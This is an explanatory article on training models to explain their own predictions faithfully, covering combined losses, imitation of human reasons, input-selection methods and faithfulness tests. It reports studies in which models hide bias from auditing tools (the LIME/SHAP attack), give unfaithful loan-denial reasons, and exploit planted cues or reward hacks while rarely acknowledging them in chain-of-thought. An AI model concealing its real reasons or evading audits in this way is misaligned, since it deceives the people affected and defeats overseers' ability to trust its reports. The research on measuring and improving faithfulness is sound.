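# Training Models to Explain Their Own Predictions Faithfully

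## What it means to train a model to explain itself

Machine learning models now inform decisions about loans and medical diagnoses, and the people affected often want to know why a model decided as it did. One way to tell them is to train the model to explain itself, which means training it both to predict well and to report what produced each prediction. The model being explained is called the target model. The explainer produces the explanation, and it may be a separate model, a part of the target model or the target model itself.

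Consider a classifier that reads an applicant's income, debts, requested loan and postcode, and outputs "approve" or "deny". Suppose it has learned to rely on the postcode because, in past data, borrowers in some districts repaid more often than those in others. It denies an applicant and gives the reason "income too low". A loan officer would find this reason plausible, but it names the wrong cause. The classifier would still deny the loan if the income on the application were doubled, but would approve it if only the postcode were changed.

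The error also matters legally. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018) points out that postcode correlates highly with race in the United States, so a lender who uses it risks redlining, the denial of services to neighbourhoods where mainly racial minorities live. US lenders must also give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret this rule as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

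Language models already behave somewhat like the imagined classifier. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population. The other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area and left the applicant's finances unchanged. The largest gap in denial rates was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications after the switch. Where the model denied both versions, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the originals and 25.4% of the altered copies, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. A related model tuned for finance cited credit history more often for minority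 neighbourhoods in 7 of 15 comparisons, even though the prompt contained no credit information.

These models had to pick from nine standard reason codes, none of which mentions the neighbourhood, so the format made a faithful answer difficult. The prompts also lacked the credit scores and assets that real underwriters see, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood figures. Still, instructing Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not make its reasons faithful. The average gap in denials fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the model began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, which it had not done before.

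### Faithful and plausible explanations

"Income too low" is a plausible explanation, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not correctly report what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two properties and that this was dangerous. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give.

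Human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who could tell by reading it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the strange highlights would warn them about bad answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. A developer who rewards explanations for pleasing readers, or for resembling explanations that people wrote, is training for plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this as a mismatch of incentives, because the reader wants to understand the decision process while the model has an incentive to persuade.

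Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which can give conflicting results. In a credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A common method based on Shapley values divides joint effects among the factors behind them, so it assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation. A notice with room for two reasons would then name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. Whether this notice is more faithful than one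 that names utilisation depends on whether a "reason" means a share of responsibility or the effect of changing one factor. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree.

### Explanations fitted afterwards and explanations trained in

Many explanation methods don't change the model they explain. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, feed altered copies of an input to the finished model, record the outputs and fit a simple summary of which features mattered. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that a builder can deliberately defeat both tools. One of its classifiers, which used records of about 1,000 German loan applicants, made decisions by gender alone. A second component recognised the artificial inputs that the tools generate and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools' summaries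 hid the bias. The attack shows that these tools cannot rule out deliberate deception, but it doesn't show how often they mislead when the builder is honest.

To train explanations, a developer adjusts the explainer until its explanations score well. Fitting an explanation afterwards does not allow this adjustment. But the adjustment does not by itself make the explanations faithful, because what the explainer learns depends on what the training measures. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learned from human-written explanations, whose output has no guarantee of faithfulness.

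### What a second loss term does

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on an example. For the loan classifier, a standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more examples.

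If the loss covers only the prediction, the gradient carries no information about whether the explanation "income too low" is true. Developers therefore add an explanation loss, multiplied by an explanation weight, λ, that sets how much it counts. Suppose this loss compares the stated reason with the measured effect of changing each field in the application. If the classifier relies on postcode, the loss penalises "income", and the gradient pushes the explainer towards "postcode". The penalty would also fall if the classifier started to rely on income. Either change makes the explanation true, but the second alters the classifier's decisions, which defeats the purpose if the aim was to explain an existing model.

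Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to write free-text explanations. The model generates several explanations, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called a reward, and it works like a loss with the sign reversed.

Either way, the developer needs evidence about what produced the output. The application with a different postcode is a counterfactual input, a changed version of an input that shows whether the output changes too. Counterfactual inputs can also be used to test an explanation with a simulator, a person or model that reads the explanation and tries to predict what the target model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulators for 18 target models and 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions. The simulators predicted each target model's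 answer to the changed question with and without its explanation of the original answer. Depending on the target model, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the simulators' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. Developers can use such gains as a training reward.

In the same experiment, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every simulator. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited "the principle of not taking active measures", but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

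Evidence can also come from inside the network. At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation. A researcher can replace one applicant's activation with that of an applicant who differs only in postcode. If the decision flips, this suggests that the postcode helped cause the decision, and the test doesn't rely on anything the model writes.

### Two senses of "faithful by design"

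Developers sometimes describe a model as faithful by design, which can mean two different things. One is that the model computes its prediction from the explanation. For example, a selector network might pick a few fields from the loan application and pass only those to a predictor network. If the selector leaves out the postcode, the predictor doesn't receive it, but the postcode can still drive the decision because the selector has access to it. The selector could learn to pass on the income field for applicants from one district and the debt field for everyone else, and the predictor could learn to treat the choice of field as a signal. Researchers call this leakage, and the explanation would not disclose that the decision depended on the postcode.

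The same limit applies when the explanation is a computer program. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a model translates a question into code and a solver runs the code to get the answer. The answer follows from the code, but nothing explains why the model wrote that code rather than some other. The method also does not extend to open-ended questions that are hard to translate into symbols.

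Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a language model writes before its answer, can appear to have this structure too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that reasoning written before an answer did not necessarily cause it. The paper tests this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and checking which answer the model then gives. If further sentences no longer change the answer, it was probably determined before the model wrote them. Those sentences may still describe the real grounds for the answer, and reasoning that does affect the answer may still omit something important. Jacovi and Goldberg treat built-in interpretability as a claim that needs checking. Attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each word, were once accepted as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on them.

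The other claim is that the developer rewarded the explanation in training for matching measured causes. The prediction need not depend on the explanation. Suppose a lender measures which field drove each of 10,000 decisions and trains the explainer to name it. The explainer may have learned to draw on the computation that produced the decision, or it may have learned that denials in certain districts usually go with the label "postcode". Either method would score well on familiar applications, but the two would give different explanations when the classifier changed or an unusual applicant applied.

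### Why training on answers alone falls short

In April 2025 Anthropic tested whether good explanations emerge on their own once a model learns to answer well. The tests used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They established that the models were using the cues, then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the cause.

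Anthropic also trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. The researchers expected that a model that needed its written reasoning more would also mention more of what influenced it. The rate at which it did so rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions across academic subjects, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The model learned to exploit the cue in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The reward did not depend on an accurate account, just as the loan classifier's prediction loss did not depend on naming the postcode.

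These results cover two models from early 2025, on contrived quizzes that the models could often answer without written reasoning. Young's March 2026 measurement used the same six types of cue, in new wording, on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a model switched its answer to match the cue, how often its reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The rate also depended on the type of cue, averaging 35.5% when the cue claimed that the model had given the same answer before and 79.4% when it presented the answer as stolen from an answer key.

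DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the 2025 figure, but the two numbers are not comparable. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed since. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference, as one automated method found acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 answers and another found it in 82.6% of the same answers. A cruder keyword count found a mention of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses to the user, so a person who reads only the response would usually not see the cue mentioned.

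Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text cannot convey everything in a network's computation. In some models, more than half of the chains that fail the cue test pass other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to treating the 25% as a general measure of honesty, but the explanation given to the rejected loan applicant should still mention the postcode.

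Tests without planted cues can give very different rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued coherently each time. The rate reached 13% among production models, but was 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Both of these models often left planted cues out of their explanations in other tests, but this test detects only biases that lead to contradictory answers.

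### The order of work

A developer who wants the loan classifier to name the postcode must first choose the explanation term, which defines what counts as a good explanation. The term needs supervision, so someone must alter thousands of applications and record which changes flip the decision, collect simulators' predictions, or look for causes in the activations. The developer then trains the model, giving the explanation term enough weight to matter but not so much that the classifier stops being useful. During training, the developer has to watch for leakage, changes in the decisions themselves, and explanations that satisfy the grader without being true. The final test should use applications and, where possible, measures of faithfulness that were not used in training, since an explainer can learn to score well on one measure without learning what drives the decisions.

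## Setting up the combined loss

The usual way to train a model on both goals is to add the two losses:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0.5, a fall of 1 in the explanation loss offsets a rise of 0.5 in the prediction loss.

Suppose a lender asks loan officers to write a reason for each past denial and uses these reasons as reference explanations. For the applicant in the earlier example, the officer wrote "income too low". The explanation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the officer's reason. Two versions of the loan model both rely on the postcode and have a prediction loss of 0.30. The first assigns the officer's reason a probability of about 0.90, so its explanation loss is 0.10. The second usually gives the postcode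 as its reason and assigns the officer's reason a probability of about 0.41, so its explanation loss is 0.90.

| Explanation | Prediction loss | Explanation loss | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Income too low" (false) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| "Postcode" (true) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Training favours the false explanation, and raising λ makes this worse because the gap between the total losses is 0.8 × λ. At λ = 0.5, the version with the false explanation would still have the lower total loss even if its prediction loss rose to 0.69. The remedy is to use a different reference, such as the measured effect of changing each field.

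The designer has to decide what to compare the explanation with, whether the model explains before or after it answers, which parameters serve both goals, and how to set λ.

### Imitating human explanations

The simplest explanation loss trains a model to reproduce reasons that people gave. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compares this to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor gives the right decision and the reason for each of several example applications. The method combines each decision and its reason into a single class, such as "deny, insufficient salary" or "deny, too much existing debt". Any ordinary classifier can learn these classes, and a final step splits the predicted class back into a decision and a reason.

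This method has only one loss, but it covers both goals. The probability of a decision and reason together is the probability of the decision times the probability of the reason given that decision. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(decision, reason) = −log p(decision) − log p(reason | decision)

This is the combined loss with λ fixed at 1.

Hind and colleagues tried the method on tic-tac-toe, labelling 4,520 board positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons, such as "win" or "block". A small neural network trained only on the moves chose the preferred one 96.5% of the time. When also trained on the reasons, it chose the preferred move 97.4% of the time and got both the move and the reason right 96.3% of the time. On about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, adding reasons raised accuracy from 99.2% to 99.6%, and 99.4% of the predicted reasons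 were correct.

The credit result is weak evidence because no loan officer supplied the reasons. The researchers generated them from two short rules, which matched only 72% of the real repayment outcomes. They then changed the outcomes that disagreed with the rules. The classifier only had to recover those rules from data that followed them perfectly, and the researchers acknowledge that its accuracy may be artificially high. They also describe their aim as replicating a human expert's reasoning rather than probing the model's. The method never compares the stated reason with what drove the classifier's decision.

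Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI* to train models to write reasons in full sentences. They paid crowd workers to explain about 570,000 examples from a language benchmark. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise is about an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis is about an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

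Their network has an encoder that turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier uses this list to choose the label, and a text generator uses the list and the label to write the explanation. The loss is

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

Dividing the combined loss by α gives the usual form, with λ = (1 − α)/α. The weighting matters because the explanation loss sums a term for every word. If a model gives each of 15 words a probability of 0.5, its explanation loss is about 10.4, while a label with the same probability has a loss of 0.69. The researchers tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 (λ ≈ 0.67) because it gave the best label accuracy on held-out examples.

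Adding explanations barely reduced the network's accuracy on the test set, from 84.01% to 83.96%. But when the researchers read the explanations for 80 correctly labelled examples, they judged only about 35% correct. This may be partly because they chose the settings by label accuracy alone.

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) trains T5, a general language model, to write the answer and the explanation as one text, instead of using separate parts. Given "explain sentiment:" and a film review, the model learns to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model uses all its parameters for both. The loss is T5's usual one, which adds a term for each token, so there is no λ to set, and a longer explanation contributes more terms.

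The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test examples correctly. Human raters judged that 90% of its explanations supported its label, compared with 78% of the human-written explanations in the dataset. With only 100 human explanations in its training data, the model still beat the previous best score for overlap with the reference texts. This suggests that T5 could already write plausible reasons and that the examples mainly taught it when to give them and in what form.

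The raters saw the input, the label and the explanation, so they could judge only whether the explanation was plausible. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Human references can also be implausible. In CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written reasons, the reference explanation for why one fills a printer with ink is "health complications". Raters approved only 16% of the CoS-E reference explanations they saw and 30% of the model's. The imitation loss still penalises a model for departing from such references.

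### Penalising reliance on irrelevant features

A person who cannot write out the right reason may still know what the model should ignore. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) let annotators mark input features as irrelevant and penalised the model for responding to them. For example n and feature d, the mark A is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The explanation is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. The explanation loss is

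Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

where xₙd is the value of the feature and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Suppose that the gradient in the loan model is 3 for the postcode and 2 for income, and an annotator has marked only the postcode. The penalty is 3² = 9, and income adds nothing. If training reduces the postcode gradient to 1, the penalty falls to 1.

The researchers shrank the gradients of irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be. They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored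 accuracy to about 96%. In a toy task that two different rules could solve, the penalty switched the network from one rule to the other. Marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included some of them.

This penalty changes how the model decides, whereas a model can satisfy an imitation loss by changing only the text it writes. Marking the postcode as irrelevant would push the loan classifier to stop using it. A lender who wants a fairer classifier would welcome this. A lender who wants to explain the existing classifier would need to keep its decisions the same, for instance by adding a behavioural regulariser, which penalises the model when its ordinary answers drift from its earlier ones.

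The penalty also covers only small changes to the input. Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two decisions. A classifier that is very sure of a denial might therefore be insensitive to a slight change in a marked feature but reverse its decision after a large one.

### Explaining before or after answering

In the e-SNLI network described above, the classifier chooses a label and the generator then justifies it. Camburu and colleagues also built the reverse design, in which one network writes an explanation and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.7%, but the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 64%. The change in order does not account for all of this improvement. The 64% system also had an attention mechanism, which gave the generator access to individual words in the input,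 and a version without it reached 50%. The researchers also chose the settings for both versions by how well the systems modelled the explanations.

When the explanation comes first, the answer depends on it. But the network that writes the explanation has to settle on an answer, at least implicitly, in order to argue for it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) found that a classifier given only the human explanations in e-SNLI recovered the correct label 97.7% of the time. The wording nearly always reveals the label, which makes leakage easy. A loan model could decide to deny a loan because of the postcode and write "income too low", and its second network would read those words and deny the loan.

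The same researchers compared explain-first models with models that answer and explain together, all based on a 220-million-parameter T5. They measured how often a classifier could pick the right answer from the explanation alone. On three-choice CoS-E questions, it succeeded with 53.5% of the explanations from the explain-first model, 62.0% of those from the joint model and 84.8% of those that people wrote. On e-SNLI, it succeeded with 89.1% for the explain-first model and 90.5% for the joint model. The explain-first model's explanation generator was trained without the correct answers, which probably hurt it more on CoS-E, where the answer choices vary from question to question and the training set is much smaller.

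An explanation may also contain too little information to identify the answer. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This is a sensible reply, but a network given only the explanation and the answer choices has to infer the question. Giving the classifier the question as well as the human explanation raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, and from 68.6% to 80.8% on a five-choice version of the dataset.

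Answering first avoids these problems, but then the answer need not depend on the explanation. Shared parameters are meant to connect the two. The two networks in the explain-first design share no parameters, while the original e-SNLI network shares its encoder and WT5 shares everything. Sharing lets the explanation loss change the computation behind the answer, but it does not force the answer and the explanation to rely on the same information. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn to do both tasks well and keep them separate.

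### Whether answers and reasons are connected

To find out whether this happens, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two tests on the T5 models that answer first. In one, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If only the answers or only the explanations broke down, the two could not be strongly connected. On three-choice CoS-E, both held up until the variance of the noise reached 15, and both had failed by 20. The pattern was similar on the other datasets.

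The researchers also tested whether the same words mattered for the answer and the explanation. They used gradients to rank the input words by their importance for the answer, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model on what remained. This made the explanations worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also lowered the accuracy of the answers.

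These results are evidence against the worry that the network runs two unrelated computations, but they are much weaker evidence that the explanations are true. At the noise level where both outputs failed, the model was producing gibberish, so the shared failure may only show that the whole network had broken down. A false explanation can also pass both tests. Suppose the loan model reads the postcode, decides to deny the loan, and then writes the reason that officers most often give for denials. The postcode affects both the decision and the explanation, and enough noise would spoil both, but the explanation still gives "income too low" as the reason. The researchers describe the tests as checking a necessary condition for faithfulness, not a sufficient one.

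Another approach is to look for explanations that contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with the e-SNLI system that explains first. They produced contradictory versions of each explanation, for example by deleting a "not". A network they had trained to work backwards from explanations then proposed new hypotheses that might lead the system to write those versions.

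The researchers ran the search on 9,824 test examples and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They estimate that about 443 of these came from realistic inputs. In one pair, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow, the system generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". When the hypothesis was only that he is outside, it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search counted only exact matches with its target wording, so it probably missed other pairs. But the researchers found no contradictions when they looked through examples by hand, which suggests that such pairs are uncommon unless someone searches for them.

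A contradictory pair shows that there is an error, but the error may be in the decision rather than in the report of it. In this system, the label comes only from the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did produce the wrong label. It is still unknown why the system wrote that statement.

### Choosing the explanation weight

The value of λ has little meaning by itself, because it depends on the units of the two losses. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) used 0.001 for the same kind of penalty on images of simple shapes. Both values were meant to make the two terms in the total loss about equal in size.

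Ross's team found that this rule picked out the range with the highest test accuracy, and that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the prediction loss became negligible and the model did no better than random guessing. They advise against the common practice of choosing the weight with the best accuracy on held-out data, because a model that relies on the telltale grey squares in the training digits will score very well if the held-out digits have them too.

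The program can also learn the weights during training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the label. If P is the prediction loss and E the explanation loss, their total is

P / 2σ₁² + E / 2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are extra numbers that training adjusts along with the model. A larger σ shrinks the weight on its loss, and the logarithms stop σ from growing without limit. For given losses, the total is lowest when σ₁² = P and σ₂² = E. Each weighted loss then equals one half, so the method balances the terms automatically, and the implied λ is P/E. For the two loan models above, this gives λ = 3 with the false explanation and λ = 0.33 with the true one. The total is still lower for the false explanation, by about 1.1, so automatic weighting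 does not correct a bad reference.

Islam and Surdeanu took their reference explanations from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, and kept its word labels only when it rejected the false premise. On two of the three datasets, the joint models scored within one point of classifiers trained only on the safety label, measured by F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases. On the third, ToxicChat, the medium-sized model's score fell from 76.6 to 68.7 and the large model's rose from 74.5 to 78.6.

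The researchers also tested faithfulness by masking the words the model had marked as unsafe. On one dataset, masking the top three cut the large model's score from 87.8 to 37.8, which shows that the classifier responds to those words. However, removing the most alarming words from a prompt changes what it asks for and would affect most safety classifiers, regardless of their explanations. Masking other words for comparison would better test whether the explanation had picked out the ones that mattered most.

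### Effects on accuracy and training

Ross's team restored lost accuracy by adding an explanation term, and the e-SNLI network kept its accuracy almost unchanged. But Tao and Shokri argue that for image classifiers, training on a joint loss often does no better than training on labels alone. They give two reasons. First, many methods for measuring which pixels a model relies on are unreliable, so the explanation loss may be correcting the wrong thing. Second, the two losses can push the same parameter in opposite directions. If the gradient of the prediction loss for some parameter is 2, the gradient of the explanation loss is −4 and λ is 0.5, the combined gradient is 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, so the parameter doesn't change even though neither loss is at its minimum.

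One proposed method alternates between two updates. In each cycle, it first updates the whole network to reduce the prediction loss. It then blanks out everything in the image except the region that a person marked as the reason, and compares the network's internal features for the full and blanked images. It updates only a small added layer to bring the two sets of features closer together.

The researchers trained classifiers on 50 simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. They tested the classifiers on bare triangles and circles to see whether they had learned the rule about heads. Training on labels alone gave 58.7% accuracy, adding a gradient penalty gave 61.6%, and alternating gave 77.2%. With 1,000 drawings, the accuracies were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%, respectively.

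Conflicting gradients may not be the main reason for this advantage. When the researchers kept the added layer but trained on both losses at once, final accuracy on one synthetic dataset with 50 images was 74.9%, against 75.0% for the alternating method. The alternating method learned faster, reaching 70.4% after 20 passes through the data against 63.2%, and the researchers report a clearer benefit on photographs of birds. All of these tests used small networks and two-way choices. They measured whether the networks learned the intended rule, not whether a network reports the rule it uses.

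An explanation term can also use the model's own behaviour. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained models to classify a text and select the sentences that justify the label. They began with a loss for matching sentences that people had marked, then added further terms, all with equal weight. A consistency term penalises the model if its sentence scores change when random words are masked. A confidence term makes the sentence scores reflect how sure the model is of its label. A faithfulness term rewards the model if the selected sentences alone lead to the same prediction and the remaining sentences do not, with a penalty for selecting too many or too few.

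The consistency term raised classification scores on all three datasets, from 89.3 to 89.7 on fact-checking, from 71.0 to 71.7 on reading comprehension, and from 87.4 to 90.0 on film reviews. A label-only model from earlier work scored 90.2, 67.3 and 90.1 respectively, so the joint model was clearly ahead only on reading comprehension. The confidence term helped on film reviews but lowered the fact-checking score to 87.9.

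With the faithfulness term, 97.4% of the model's fact-checking predictions stayed the same when it saw only the sentences it had selected, up from 85.1% without the term. But 83.6% of predictions also stayed the same when it saw only the sentences it had not selected. This is partly because the model could often answer without any evidence, scoring above 73 from the claim alone. When a model can do that, its prediction will stay the same under almost any selection, so the test is weak evidence of which sentences it used.

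Atanasova and colleagues then removed the human-marked sentences from training. On fact-checking, agreement with the human selections fell from 93.9 to between 46.9 and 57.5, depending on which of the other terms remained. They conclude that models need human annotations to make the right predictions for the right reasons. This conclusion is about teaching a model to use the evidence people consider relevant. Low agreement with people does not show that the selected sentences differ from the ones the model used.

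In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) made a broader comparison, training 224 models to detect seven diseases in chest X-rays with eight versions of the loss and four explanation weights from 0.25 to 1. The explanation was a heat map, computed from the network's gradients, showing the areas that contributed to the diagnosis. The explanation loss was the share of the hottest half of the map that lay outside boxes drawn by radiologists.

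As the weight on the explanation loss rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the spread widened, which suggests that the stronger penalty harmed some models. A larger share of the total heat fell inside the radiologists' boxes, but the maps touched fewer of the boxes. The share of the hottest half that lay inside the boxes also fell. The explanation loss is one minus this share, so a larger weight increased the loss it was meant to reduce. The published formula may be part of the problem, because it converts the heat map to ones and zeros before scoring it. That step passes no gradient back to the network unless the program replaces it with a smoother version.

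The boxes show where radiologists saw signs of disease, so a closer match with them is evidence that a heat map is plausible, though the researchers treat it as greater faithfulness. Testing whether the network relied on those areas would require changing them and seeing whether the diagnosis changed.

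## Explaining by selecting parts of the input

Most of the explanation losses described so far compare an explanation with something a person wrote or marked. Developers don't need this reference if they pair a selector with a predictor. The selector keeps part of the input as the explanation, and the explanation loss measures how much it keeps.

For a loan application, the selector receives every field and outputs a mask, which has a 1 for each field to keep and a 0 for each field to hide. The program replaces the hidden fields with a blank value, often zero, and passes the result to the predictor, which approves or denies the loan. The training loss is

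total loss = prediction loss + λ × number of fields kept

The program then adjusts both networks to lower this total. At λ = 0.1, keeping another field lowers the total only if it cuts the prediction loss by more than 0.1, so fields that don't help should drop out.

This design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the choice of words can itself leak information to the predictor. Some researchers nevertheless treat it as a guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says that the predictor uses only the selected words, "thus ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

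### Training through a yes-or-no choice

A mask contains only ones and zeros, so a slight change in the selector's parameters usually does not change the mask, which leaves no gradient for training. The main methods differ in how they train the selector despite this.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a pair of networks to predict star ratings from beer reviews and to pick out the words that justify each rating, known as the rationale. Nobody told the networks which words were right. For a true rating y and a predicted rating ŷ, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is

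(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and hidden words)

The last term favours phrases over scattered words. If λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, keeping the six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from one review adds 0.06 for length and 0.04 for the two switches at its start and end. Six scattered words would also add 0.06 for length, but 0.24 for twelve switches.

The selector outputs probabilities of keeping each word, and the program samples several masks from them. The probabilities change smoothly with the selector's parameters even though the masks do not, which allows the program to use the identity

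gradient of the expected loss = average of (loss × gradient of the mask's log probability)

If one sampled mask has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.6, the update gives three times as much weight to lowering the log probability of the second. Over many samples, masks with low losses become more likely.

The researchers tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had labelled which aspect of the beer each sentence describes. Of the words selected to explain the rating for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. A model that used attention weights reached 80.6% while selecting about the same amount of text. These scores measure how well the selections match human labels, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

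Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used a selector to explain an existing classifier. Their method, L2X, sets a number of features to keep, k, and trains a predictor to reproduce the classifier's output from those features. As *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) restates the objective, training maximises the average of

Σ_y p_m(y | x) × log p_θ(y | kept features)

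where p_m is the existing classifier's probability for output y and p_θ is the predictor's. This approximates the mutual information between the kept features and the output, which is the amount that knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. The predictor is a separate network from the target model, so a good match between their outputs does not prove that the target model relied on the kept features.

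L2X gets its gradient by weighting features instead of keeping or dropping each one outright. It adds random noise to the selector's score for each feature and converts the noisy scores into weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the highest score. It repeats this k times with fresh noise, gives each feature the largest of its k weights, and multiplies the feature by that weight, so features with weights near zero almost disappear. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the gradient can pass from the predictor back to the selector. The drawback is that the developer must choose k in advance and use the same k for every input.

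*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. Like Lei's method, it samples masks and penalises their size. It also has a third network, the baseline, that predicts from the full input. It scores each mask by comparing the predictor's performance with the baseline's. If both do badly on an unusual application, the mask doesn't get a bad score merely because the case was hard. This comparison makes the gradient less noisy without changing which masks are best.

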